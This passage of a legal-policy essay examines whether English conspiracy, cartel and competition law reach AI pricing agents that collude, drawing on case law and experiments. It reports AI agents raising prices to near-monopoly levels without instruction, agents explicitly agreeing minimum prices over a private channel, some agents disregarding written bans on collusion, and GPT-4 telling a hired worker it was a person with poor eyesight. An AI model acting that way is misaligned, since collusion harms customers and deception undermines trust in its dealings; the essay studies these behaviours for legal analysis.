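The company then "also commits the offence". A head of pricing at a national retailer could well be a senior manager even if he has never attended a board meeting, though a junior analyst who installed the software probably would not be. The third condition can be met even if the company never authorised a crime. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes*, another law firm's note, quotes the government's explanation that it is enough if the act "was of a type that the senior manager was authorised to undertake". A head of pricing who agreed a price would probably be acting within his authority, because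 agreeing a price is close enough to setting one.

Lawyers disagree about whether the old test survives. Spencer West's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes section 250 as replacing it, while an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the new rule as an alternative to it. The second reading fits the Act better, because section 250 repeals the 2023 provisions but does not change the common law.

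On either reading, A Ltd is not guilty in Asil and Wollmann's example. Section 250 defines a senior manager as an "individual", so a pricing agent cannot be one even if it sets all the company's prices. The company is also liable only if a human being has committed the whole offence, including its mental element, and A's manager has not. It is a separate question whether he would have the necessary intention if he found the emails and let the deal continue. Section 250 also cannot supply the second conspirator, because it applies only once the manager has conspired with somebody.

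English courts have not been willing to combine the knowledge of several innocent people either. After the Southall rail crash of 1997, the Court of Appeal held that a train company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless the prosecution could identify an individual who was guilty of it. Parliament has since changed the law on corporate manslaughter, but section 250 follows the older approach and requires one guilty manager. If one employee at A bought the pricing agent, another gave it the email account and a third saw a puzzling message from B, the prosecution could not combine what they knew to convict A under section 250.

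The American rule is broader in most respects. Under respondeat superior the offender can be a junior employee, and the company can be guilty even if he disobeyed express instructions, such as a ban on contacting competitors. Slaughter and May point out that section 250 is broader in one respect, because American prosecutors must show that the offender meant to benefit the company and English prosecutors need not. English law makes employers vicariously liable for some crimes, mostly regulatory offences that require no guilty mind, but not for conspiracy.

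### Whether section 250 reaches the cartel offence

Suppose A's head of pricing agrees with his counterpart at B to charge £20. He has committed the cartel offence, which only an individual can commit. It is unclear whether section 250 makes A Ltd guilty anyway.

Read literally, the section covers crimes that only individuals can commit, because it applies where a senior manager commits "an offence under the law of England and Wales" and makes no exception for such crimes. It does make an exception for conduct entirely outside the United Kingdom, if the organisation would not have been guilty had the conduct been its own. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament considered cases where the organisation would not itself have been guilty, and exempted them only when the conduct took place abroad. Sentencing would not be an obstacle, because a court can impose a fine for the cartel offence.

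Spencer West, however, read section 250 as covering any crime "where a company is capable of being a principal offender", which would exclude the cartel offence. That reading respects Parliament's choice in 2002 to aim the offence at people, when competition law already provided for fines on companies. The exception for conduct abroad is also probably narrower in purpose, meant to stop a British manager's crime overseas from making a foreign company liable here. If Parliament had meant to turn a crime for individuals into a crime for companies, it would probably have said so more clearly. But the literal reading is respectable, and a court could adopt it.

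Charging the company with conspiracy might avoid the difficulty, because a company can be party to a conspiracy in which someone else is to commit the crime. If the two heads of pricing conspired for one of them to commit the cartel offence, section 250 would make A Ltd guilty of conspiracy even on Spencer West's reading. A judge might still see this as a way round the word "individual" in section 188.

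### A guilty person and a blameless instrument

English courts have long convicted people who get somebody else to do the criminal act for them. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, but neither the nurse nor the child had committed a crime. Lawyers call a person in their position an innocent agent, and treat the agent's act as that of the person who set the crime in motion.

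A pricing agent is blameless in a stronger sense, because it cannot be guilty of anything. A court may not need the doctrine of innocent agency, since someone who uses a machine to commit a crime has committed it himself, as he would with a gun or a letter. But a language model generates the wording of its messages and perhaps determines their timing, so the comparison with a human go-between is useful. In *Michael*, the mother was responsible for the death even though it came about in a way she had not planned. Similarly, an owner who wanted a deal with B could hardly deny responsibility because his agent worded an email differently from how he would have.

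Innocent agency does not cover Asil and Wollmann's example, because it requires a guilty person acting through a blameless one. The mother in *Michael* meant to kill, whereas A's manager did not mean to fix prices and may not have known that anyone had suggested it. The doctrine can treat the agent's email as the manager's act, but it cannot attribute to him an intention he did not have.

### Three exchanges

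In the example, B's manager has deliberately accepted a proposal to fix prices. Asil and Wollmann assume he has the necessary intent under American law. In English law he has not conspired, because no other person was party to the agreement. He has not committed the full cartel offence either, because section 188 also requires "one or more other persons".

B's manager may, however, have attempted it. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting something impossible, and a court judges his intention on the facts as he believed them. If B's manager thought that A's sales manager had written to him, he was trying to agree with a human competitor, and his reply was his last step towards doing so. The mistake is realistic. In a test that Asil and Wollmann describe, GPT-4 hired a worker through an online platform to solve a visual puzzle. When he asked whether it was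 a robot, it told him it was a person with poor eyesight.

If B's manager knew that he was writing to software, his guilt would depend on whether he thought A's owner had approved the proposal. If he did, he was still trying to agree with A's owner. But he might have realised that nobody at A knew about the proposal, and accepted it to make a badly supervised program raise its price. He would then be exploiting a rival's software rather than attempting to agree with a person. So English law could convict the man who received the proposal and acquit everyone at the firm whose agent sent it. This result is awkward, although he is the only person involved who chose to fix a price.

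Now suppose that B has an agent too. While both owners are asleep, A's agent proposes £20 and B's agent replies "agreed". This is the exchange in the Law Commission's example. Nobody has committed conspiracy or attempted the cartel offence, because no human has tried to agree to anything. The messages are much better evidence than two matching prices that the agents coordinated, but they don't show that the owners agreed to anything.

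The position could change in the morning. If A's owner reads the messages and tells his agent to confirm the deal, and B's owner reads the confirmation and tells his own agent to accept it, the owners have exchanged promises through their software, and their agreement dates from that second exchange. If only A's owner replies and B's owner never looks at the messages, still only one person has agreed, though A's owner may have attempted the cartel offence. The case is harder if both owners read the messages and neither replies. Each then knows that his agent has made a promise in words, which he would not know from a price chart, but neither has told the other that he accepts the deal.

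In the third exchange, A's owner tells his agent, "Get B to stop undercutting us. Offer to stay at £20 if they will." The agent writes to B's manager, who accepts. A's owner authorised the proposal and B's manager accepted it, so both have committed the cartel offence, although software wrote A's emails. The same would be true if A's owner had left the figure to the agent.

If B's manager refuses, A's owner may be guilty of an attempt, just as if he had written the email himself. The same is true if B's agent accepts without any human at B knowing. But if B's owner had separately told his agent to seek a deal with A, and the two agents made one overnight, the owners have probably agreed before either wakes up. Each sent out an offer meant for the other and authorised his agent to close the deal. A defence lawyer could argue that neither owner yet knew of the other's consent, so there were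 only two private wishes. But the argument is weaker because the owners chose their agents to communicate those wishes, and the agents did so.

Real instructions are likely to be vaguer. An owner might write, "Do whatever it takes to end this price war." He may have meant a better product range or a loyalty scheme, or he may have hoped for a cartel and preferred not to say so. The instruction alone would not make a jury sure which he meant, so it would also have to consider whatever else he wrote and what he did when the agent reported back.

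### Moltbook, and who asked for the cartel

AI agents have already argued for cartels in public, although it is uncertain how much of the idea was theirs. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post and humans may only watch. On 5 February 2026, a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels" appeared there. The barristers McCormick and White (2026) report in *The robots are coming* that the opening post argued that cartels are "efficient cooperation" and predicted that five to ten of them would dominate the "agent economy" within six months. Hundreds of comments followed, many about how to stop members from cheating.

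McCormick and White advise scepticism about this. People send their agents to Moltbook and can ask them to post on a chosen subject, so the idea may have come from a person who was joking. They quote a cybersecurity lecturer who called the site "a wonderful piece of performance art". They still think legal responsibility could arise under competition law if somebody told an agent to deal with other agents on its own and let it set prices.

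The Moltbook thread falls well short of an agreement for the purposes of conspiracy, even if no human prompted any of it. It recommended cartels in general and contained no specific offer, such as one named shop proposing to another that they charge £20 for kettles. A comment in favour of cartels is not an acceptance either. If A's owner had told his agent to post a specific offer, and B's owner had seen it and told his agent to accept, the fact that the exchange was public would not protect them. To prove this, a prosecutor would need each owner's instructions, which would be in the records of whoever ran the agents and not in the posts on Moltbook.

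## The view that competition law, not conspiracy, should apply

A customer of shop A who pays £20 for something that would cost about £10 under competition has a real complaint, whether or not the owners conspired. The problem also arises in actual markets. *When Codes Collude* (2026), the Competition Law Association's note of a panel discussion in London, reports that the economist Gytautas Karklius cited a study of German fuel markets in which algorithmic pricing was associated with margin increases of 9% to 28%, depending on market structure.

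People who take this view accept that the collusion is harmful but think conspiracy law is the wrong way to deal with it. A conviction requires a guilty person and does not necessarily bring the price down. Competition law is mainly about businesses and markets, so a regulator can fine a company, or order it to change its pricing, without proving that anybody joined a criminal plan.

### What competitors may and may not do

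The Chapter I prohibition covers agreements and concerted practices, and only "concerted practices" could cover deployers who agreed to nothing. The meaning of that term comes mostly from the European Union's Court of Justice. Under section 60A of the Competition Act 1998, English courts must still generally follow the principles the Court had laid down by the end of 2020, though they can depart from them for certain reasons.

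Within two weeks in January 1964, the makers of aniline dyes raised most of their prices by 15% in Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Further uniform increases followed in 1965 and 1967. About ten producers supplied 80% of the market, and one of them, ICI, argued unsuccessfully that the others had merely followed a price leader. The judgment in *Dyestuffs* (1972), which appears in the University of Wrocław's *Antitrust Cases*, defines a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Parallel prices alone are not a concerted practice, but they can be strong evidence of one if they do not fit the normal conditions of the market. The dye makers had also announced some of the increases in advance, which counted against them because it let each see how the others would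 respond before committing itself.

Under *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, a business acting alone may adapt intelligently to what its competitors are doing or will probably do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with them if the object or effect is to influence their conduct or to disclose its own plans. A's owner may therefore look in B's window every morning, but he may not ring B's owner to say what he will charge next week.

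The wood pulp producers also announced their quarterly prices in advance and charged much the same as one another. The European Commission treated this as a concerted practice, but the Court largely disagreed. According to the headnote to *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), usually known as *Woodpulp*, announcing a price to customers does not by itself reduce a seller's uncertainty about its rivals, because it cannot yet be sure what they will do. Parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation". Economists appointed by the Court thought the structure of the market could explain the prices. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Dyestuffs*, although early notice did help the pulp buyers to predict their costs.

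*Anic* (1999), about a polypropylene cartel, divides the test into three parts: competitors must have concerted with one another, they must have acted on the market afterwards, and the first must have caused the second. The Court presumes that a business which took part in the contact and stayed in the market used what it learned, unless it proves otherwise. In practice, most cases depend on whether there was any contact.

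A business can also pursue a policy that its trading partners dislike but tolerate. The drug company Bayer limited its deliveries to Spanish and French wholesalers, who had been buying its heart medicine at prices about 40% below British ones and reselling it in Britain. The wholesalers kept buying from Bayer. According to the judgment, also in the University of Wrocław collection, this was not an agreement, because Bayer could carry out its policy without anyone's help. Tacit acceptance requires an invitation, express or implied, to pursue the goal jointly. This gives A's owner only limited help, because he cannot profit from charging £20 unless B follows, so his price increase looks more like an invitation than Bayer's quotas did.

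### Eturas and the message in the inbox

The case closest to pricing agents concerns Eturas, a Lithuanian company that ran an online booking system for travel agencies. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the facts from the judgment. On 25 August 2009, the company's director sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote" about cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, at least two agencies were sent a message through the system's mailbox announcing that the system would cap discounts at 3% from 2 pm. Agencies could still offer customers larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

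The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice and fined all but the one that had reported it. The finding did not require the agencies to have spoken to one another, because the authority reasoned that an agency which raised no objection could assume the others were also applying the cap. Some of the agencies replied that they had never opened the message.

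The Court of Justice took a middle course in 2016. According to Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016), an agency that knew what the message said could be presumed to have taken part. If the authority could not prove that knowledge, the "mere existence of a technical restriction" in the software was not enough. An agency that did know could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities. According to Global Compliance News, it could also do so by showing that it had systematically set prices that ignored the cap.

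Suppose that A and B use the same pricing supplier, and it sends both owners a message: "From Monday we will stop our users undercutting each other." Under *Eturas*, if A's owner reads the message and carries on as before, a court may presume that his business has joined a concerted practice, even if he disliked the idea. He could rebut that presumption by objecting in writing, telling the CMA, or continuing to undercut B and keeping proof of it. If he never opens the message, the software's behaviour alone will not be enough to make him liable, though other evidence might show that he knew of the plan.

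### Why a breach is easier to prove

In a conspiracy trial, the owner's silence after reading that message would only be evidence from which a jury might infer that he had agreed, whereas under Chapter I he would have to explain it. Chapter I also requires less of a plan. A manager does not commit the cartel offence merely by passing his future prices to a rival, but a rival who receives them and stays in the market will find it hard to deny a concerted practice.

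The regulator does not have to find a guilty individual either. At the London panel, Eve Meurgey of the CMA said that businesses should know how their pricing algorithms work, because they may breach competition law "whether they actively intend to or not", as the Competition Law Association's note puts it. The CMA can fine a business only if the breach was intentional or negligent, but negligence is far easier to prove than an intention that a crime should take place.

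A business can also be liable for coordination by an outside contractor. *VM Remonts* (2016) concerned rival bids to supply food to Latvian schools. The Court of Justice held that a business may be responsible if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen what the contractor would do and accepted the risk. An owner who gives a language model an email account and a profit target might well meet the third condition.

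That makes competition law a good fit for the exchange in which A's agent proposes £20 overnight and B's agent accepts. Neither owner has conspired, but their businesses have been in contact about future prices and have acted on that contact. A court would still have to accept that a message written by software counts as contact between the businesses. It probably would, since otherwise any cartel could avoid Chapter I by using software to send its messages. The CMA already takes a similar approach in consumer law. According to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026), the CMA's guidance makes a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

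The standard of proof is also lower. The CMA must show that a breach is more likely than not, whereas a jury must be sure. The invented figures used earlier to illustrate Kaplow's paradox gave a 51% chance that two shops with matching high prices had secretly agreed. That is far too low for a conviction. It would not prove a breach of competition law either, despite being above 50%, because under *Woodpulp* parallel prices cannot prove the case by themselves while another plausible explanation remains.

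### When the agents only read each other's prices

In the original two-shop example, competition law may fail for much the same reason as conspiracy. Each agent reads the other's public prices and adjusts its own, which *Suiker Unie* permits. Under *Woodpulp*, publishing a price to customers is not contact with a rival. Neither owner has received a message from which he could distance himself. Osborne Clarke thinks that following a rival's price unilaterally is more likely to be acceptable, and that the risk rises when a group of companies use the same algorithm.

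A regulator might have a stronger case if the agents set prices that made no sense to customers. Suppose A's agent raised its price to £20 for two minutes at three every morning, when nobody was shopping, until B's agent began to do the same. A price at which no one is likely to buy looks like a message to a rival. But *Dyestuffs* requires the businesses to cooperate "knowingly", and an owner who has not looked at the overnight records does not know anything unusual is happening. A business can be fined for a negligent breach, but negligence does not amount to the cooperation that a breach requires.

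The CMA does not claim that Chapter I covers every case. In its March 2026 post, it says that the prohibition applies to predictable agents "to the extent the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice", which leaves open when the conduct meets that test. For self-taught agents, it says only that they might learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It advises firms not to let a rival's confidential data influence their prices, to take extreme care when discussing pricing algorithms with competitors, and to consider instructing language models not to collude. It is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion and offers informants up to £250,000.

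Later statements have not settled the matter. A CMA discussion paper on AI agents raised the risk of collusion between agents "even absent explicit agreement between the humans behind those systems", as Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* puts it. But the CMA's statement of 24 November 2026 on Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, was about consumer protection (CMA, 2026). The hotels investigation concerns data that passed through a shared supplier, so it is unlikely to decide whether watching public prices is enough. The European Commission has said that it has several algorithmic pricing investigations under way, according to Slaughter and May.

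### Changing the market without blaming anyone

In its March post, the CMA also says that it may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation "without having to establish whether the businesses involved have reached a common understanding". In such an investigation, under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA decides whether any feature of a market, which can include how sellers behave, harms competition. If one does, the CMA can order changes even if nobody has broken the law.

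Competition regulators have already acted against coordination between human sellers without finding an agreement. In 2014 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that the largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating, but did not find that they had agreed to do so. Its remedies included requiring Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant and banning general letters telling customers that prices were about to rise.

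The right order for the CMA to make against A and B is less obvious. Barring each agent from responding to a price cut for 30 days would make undercutting more profitable, but not by nearly enough. A business that discounts future profit by 10% a year would still prefer to keep the price at £20 unless the delay lasted more than eight years. In a market this simple, helping a third shop to open would probably do more than regulating the software. Real markets are less stable, and a delay might work better where a seller cannot count on the high price lasting.

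Market investigations are also slow. The CMA's *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) gives limits of 12 months for an initial market study and a further 18 or 24 months for an investigation. The government plans to replace both with a single review. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, the King's Speech on 13 May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill intended to get most reviews finished within 18 to 24 months. It was still undecided whether the CMA would have to find harm to competition, as it does now, or harm to consumers. The choice would hardly matter for A and B, whose customers are paying twice the competitive price because the shops do not compete.

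The same consultation proposed stronger powers to investigate algorithms. Wiggin, a law firm, says these could include powers to make businesses produce simulated outputs or carry out specified demonstrations. The official summary of the Bill did not mention those powers, though Norton Rose Fulbright does not think the government has dropped them. Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, made the proposals. At the end of October 2026, the page for *Refining our competition regime* still said that officials were analysing the responses.

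The table sets the four routes side by side.

| | Is an agreement necessary? | State of mind | Who is liable | Standard of proof | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory conspiracy | Yes | Intention that the object offence take place, and intention or knowledge as to the facts that make it a crime | Individuals and companies | Jury must be sure | Up to the maximum for the object offence; five years for the cartel offence |
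| Cartel offence | Yes | Intention that the arrangements operate in a way section 188 covers; no dishonesty needed since 2014 | Individuals; companies possibly, through section 250 | Jury must be sure | Up to five years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both; director disqualification |
| Chapter I prohibition | No, a concerted practice is enough | Knowing cooperation for a concerted practice; intention or negligence for a fine | Businesses | More likely than not | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; damages; directors risk disqualification for up to 15 years |
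| Market investigation | No | None | Nobody, though businesses must obey any order | More likely than not | Orders about future conduct or the sale of assets; no fine for past prices |

### Harrington's proposal to test the software

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, would prohibit certain pricing algorithms rather than look for an agreement. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he argues that collusion by software that developed its own pricing rule is not unlawful under the Sherman Act, because no human communicated with a competitor. Courts look for communication because they cannot see a manager's strategy, but an investigator can find an algorithm's strategy by reading the code or running it.

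Harrington wants the law to prohibit algorithms with certain properties, such as rewarding a rival for keeping its price up and punishing it for cutting. To identify these properties, researchers would let learning agents compete many times in simulated markets and compare the pricing rules from runs with high prices with those from runs with competitive prices. They would then repeat the simulations with the suspect properties ruled out, to see whether prices fell and whether anything useful was lost.

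An investigator could then test a real agent by reading its code, or by feeding it invented prices and recording how it responds. For example, the investigator could enter a cut in B's price from £20 to £19 into A's agent. If the agent were designed to maximise only today's profit, it would charge a penny less than B, win all 100 customers and make £899. If it instead drops to £10, earns nothing for two weeks and then returns to £20, it is giving up profit to punish B. The investigator has then found the threat that supports the high price, without having to ask whether anyone made an agreement.

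Price-matching is harder to classify. Suppose A's agent matches whatever B charges. If B cuts its price to £19, A follows at once, the shops still share the customers, and each makes £450 instead of £500. B has no reason to cut, so the matching rule keeps the price at £20 as effectively as a punishment would. But shops ordinarily match competitors' price cuts, and customers like it. A ban that covered matching would outlaw behaviour that is currently lawful and often useful, but firms could easily avoid a ban that left it out.

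Even a fairly accurate test could wrongly flag many innocent businesses. If 50 out of 1,000 agents are collusive, a test that catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest would identify 45 collusive agents and 95 innocent ones. A regulator could accept these errors if a positive result only led to a closer look, but not if it led straight to a fine.

A learning agent may also behave differently a week after the test, and an agent built on a language model may behave differently if its owner rewords the instructions. At the London panel, Nissim Massarano of the law firm Clifford Chance was sceptical of compulsory "coding for compliance" because of the cost and the opacity of some models. He preferred businesses to test their own algorithms for collusive results and keep records. The testing powers in the government's consultation would let the CMA run Harrington's sort of test, but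 the ban would need new legislation.

### What California and New York have done

California and New York have passed laws aimed at pricing algorithms, but neither law goes as far as Harrington would. California's Assembly Bill 325 came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. As Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) explains, it prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" either as part of an anticompetitive agreement or while coercing somebody else to adopt a recommended price or commercial term. PYMNTS reports that a common pricing algorithm is one used by two or more people that takes in competitors' data to influence a price. The law also makes it easier to start a civil claim, since a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

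Section 340-b of New York's General Business Law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents. According to the law firm Foley, it treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if he sets rents "knowingly or with reckless disregard" on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Broadly, such software collects and analyses data from several landlords. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) reports that RealPage sued to stop the ban before it took effect. Washington State has since banned landlords from using similar software that relies on non-public data, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

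The New York law is a more interesting model for Parliament than California's, which still requires an agreement or coercion and mainly makes an agreement easier to allege. In New York, using the software in a certain way counts as an agreement, and recklessness is enough. If Parliament did the same for shops, A's owner could be liable for using a shared pricing tool without anyone proving that he had an understanding with B's owner. But both states' laws concern software that several businesses share, so neither would apply if A and B each bought a different agent that read only public prices.

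### Whether fines deter the people who decide

Supporters of criminal liability reply, with some force, that the business pays the fine but a person decides to leave the agent running. A head of pricing may collect a bonus for the extra profit and change jobs before the CMA reaches a decision. Legal 500 notes that the CMA issued decisions in 2025 about the sharing of sensitive information on UK government bonds between 2009 and 2013. After a delay that long, the shareholders who pay may not be the ones who gained. The government made much the same argument in 2001, when it proposed prison sentences for cartels because fines on companies were not deterring them.

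The fine may also be too small. At £20, shop A takes £1,000 a day, or £365,000 a year, so if it sells nothing else its maximum fine is £36,500. It earns about £500 a day more than it would under competition, so its extra earnings exceed the maximum fine after about 73 days. A large retailer that colluded on one product would face a much higher maximum relative to its gains, because the limit depends on all its sales. Customers can also claim damages. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a plan to let the CMA order compensation schemes, and those for consumers could assume a standard overcharge. But a business that expects to escape detection most of the time may still profit from colluding.

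Competition law does have one sanction for individuals. A court can disqualify a director whose company has broken the Chapter I prohibition if his conduct makes him unfit to manage a company. He need not have taken part in the breach. The court can count it against him that he had reason to suspect the breach and did nothing, or that he ought to have known of it. That would suit an owner who deliberately avoids reading his agent's records. But disqualification does not apply to a head of pricing who is not a director, and it requires a breach by the company. If the agents only watched public prices, there is no breach.

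The threat of prison also helps the CMA to uncover cartels, because the first business to report one before an investigation begins secures immunity from prosecution for any current or former staff who cooperate. Legal 500 reports nearly 250 leniency applications since 2013. Self-taught agents make the threat less effective, because an owner who does not think he has joined a cartel has no reason to report one.

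Deterrence is a good reason to hold individuals responsible, but it gives little reason to charge them with conspiracy. Prison can deter A's owner from emailing B's owner, because he knows when he is doing that. When his agent merely follows public prices, it is much harder to see what a conspiracy charge would deter him from doing, except perhaps looking at the records. If Parliament wants to punish him, it could create an offence of leaving an agent running once he knows that the agent is punishing a rival's price cuts. A prosecutor would then have to prove what he knew and what he did about it, but would not have to prove anything about B's owner.

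## Whether agents that never communicate can be said to agree

The restrictive and broader views of section 1 differ on whether two owners can agree when neither they nor their agents have communicated. The many experiments researchers have run with agents of this kind cannot settle what "agrees" means in an Act of Parliament, but they show what a prosecutor would be asking a jury to call an agreement.

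### From learning algorithms to language models

Most of the experiments use a simulated market that the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues adopted in 2020. Two sellers choose prices at the same time, round after round. Their products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts most customers but not all. Each unit costs 1.00 to supply. If the sellers compete, the price settles at about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93.

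Calvano and his colleagues used Q-learning algorithms to set prices. Each algorithm keeps a score for every price it could charge in a given situation, usually picks the price with the best score, and occasionally tries another. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price.

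Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then tried GPT-4 in the same market. Garra (2026) describes their design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. It could not send messages. The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned coordinating with anyone. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but were much higher with the warning about profitability, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. A shopkeeper who chose that version would be unlikely to think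 he was choosing to charge customers more.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and others studied petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee, margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. So the software seems to have raised prices by interacting with a rival's software, and not merely by setting prices more skilfully. Margins cannot show whether station managers had also talked.

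### Mixed markets and mismatched agents

Competing shops may well buy different models, so Lee tested what happens when they do. Lee ran eleven combinations of four commercial models 20 times each, with four sellers competing for 200 rounds in every run. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest version its company offered, with reasoning kept to a minimum. Lee instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies. Every round, each agent received the last 20 rounds of all four prices, its own sales and profit, and two short notes it had written the round before. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, at which each seller would earn about two and a half times as much.

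The table gives Lee's averages for the last 50 rounds in eight of the eleven combinations. Profit is scaled so that 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
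| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers made low profits mostly because they charged too much. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted well above the monopoly level and drove customers away. The customers who remained still paid those high prices, despite the sellers' low profits.

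Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Profit averaged 31% on this scale in mixed markets, against 40% where all four sellers used the same model, and the difference could easily be chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini's opening price was the highest, and so was the price at which it stopped cutting, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle high. The other sellers gained more from this than the Gemini sellers did. Alongside DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, and that small gap was worth about a quarter of the whole monopoly gain to DeepSeek. Lee points out that anyone looking for the firm that led prices up would find the one that gained least.

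Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined other differences between agents. They used an open DeepSeek model and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient agents, told to value future profit highly, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two agents told to value only the current round's profit priced competitively, and one agent of each kind settled 10% above that level. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the increase was 7%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm gave an increase of between 2% and 8%, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one still gave 21%. Adding sellers lowered prices only beyond three. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive level, four charged 11% and five charged 3%.

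Their theory explains why missing data makes a high price harder to sustain, and it can be applied to shops A and B. Suppose B's agent notices a price cut only with probability *r*. A gains £400 by undercutting for a day and loses £500 a day once B has responded. Staying at £20 is then worthwhile for A only if

*d* ≥ 400/(400 + 500*r*)

where *d* is, as before, the value to A today of £1 that arrives tomorrow. If B always notices, this gives the original 4/9. If B notices one cut in ten, *d* has to be at least 8/9. In a market as simple as this one, though, B would notice straight away, because all its customers would disappear.

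Technical choices that a lawyer might not ask about can matter as much. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that two agents could keep prices high if each set one price every round and saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the two agents received summaries of their own past profits and decided only every 25 rounds how often to use each possible price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications.

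A deployer may not even write the instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic guidance, which was initially blank, and had a language model revise it three times based on their results. The agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 pricing periods each, and each saw its own results but only its rival's prices. Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to its monopoly level. The agents behaved similarly in four markets that had not been used for the revisions. The revised guidance recommended keeping a stable discount or premium relative to the competitor and following its prices upwards, described there as a "ratchet". If a supplier sent guidance like this to both A and B, the case would start to resemble a hub-and-spoke arrangement,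 but no person would have written the instruction to follow price rises.

### Whether a ban or a penalty stops it

Garra repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect in the same direction. With the warning about profitability, prices ended 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. Quietly deducting a penalty from their profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 8%. Adding a third seller that picked prices at random near the competitive level pushed the other two sellers' prices below that level. These figures come from only seven runs per condition.

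Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested bans in a different market, where two sellers decide how much of two products to supply and collusion mostly means taking one product each. Without any rules, half of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. With a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, 44% did, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more than they had without it. Automatic monitoring, backed by warnings, suspensions and fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, cut the share of runs with severe collusion to 5.6%. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion in their market. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a written ban will work.

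### Anthropic's test, with and without messages

Agents that can talk to each other collude much sooner. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which between three and eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round they had explicitly agreed minimum prices. A jury would easily recognise the proposal and the acceptance, but it would still have to attribute each to a person.

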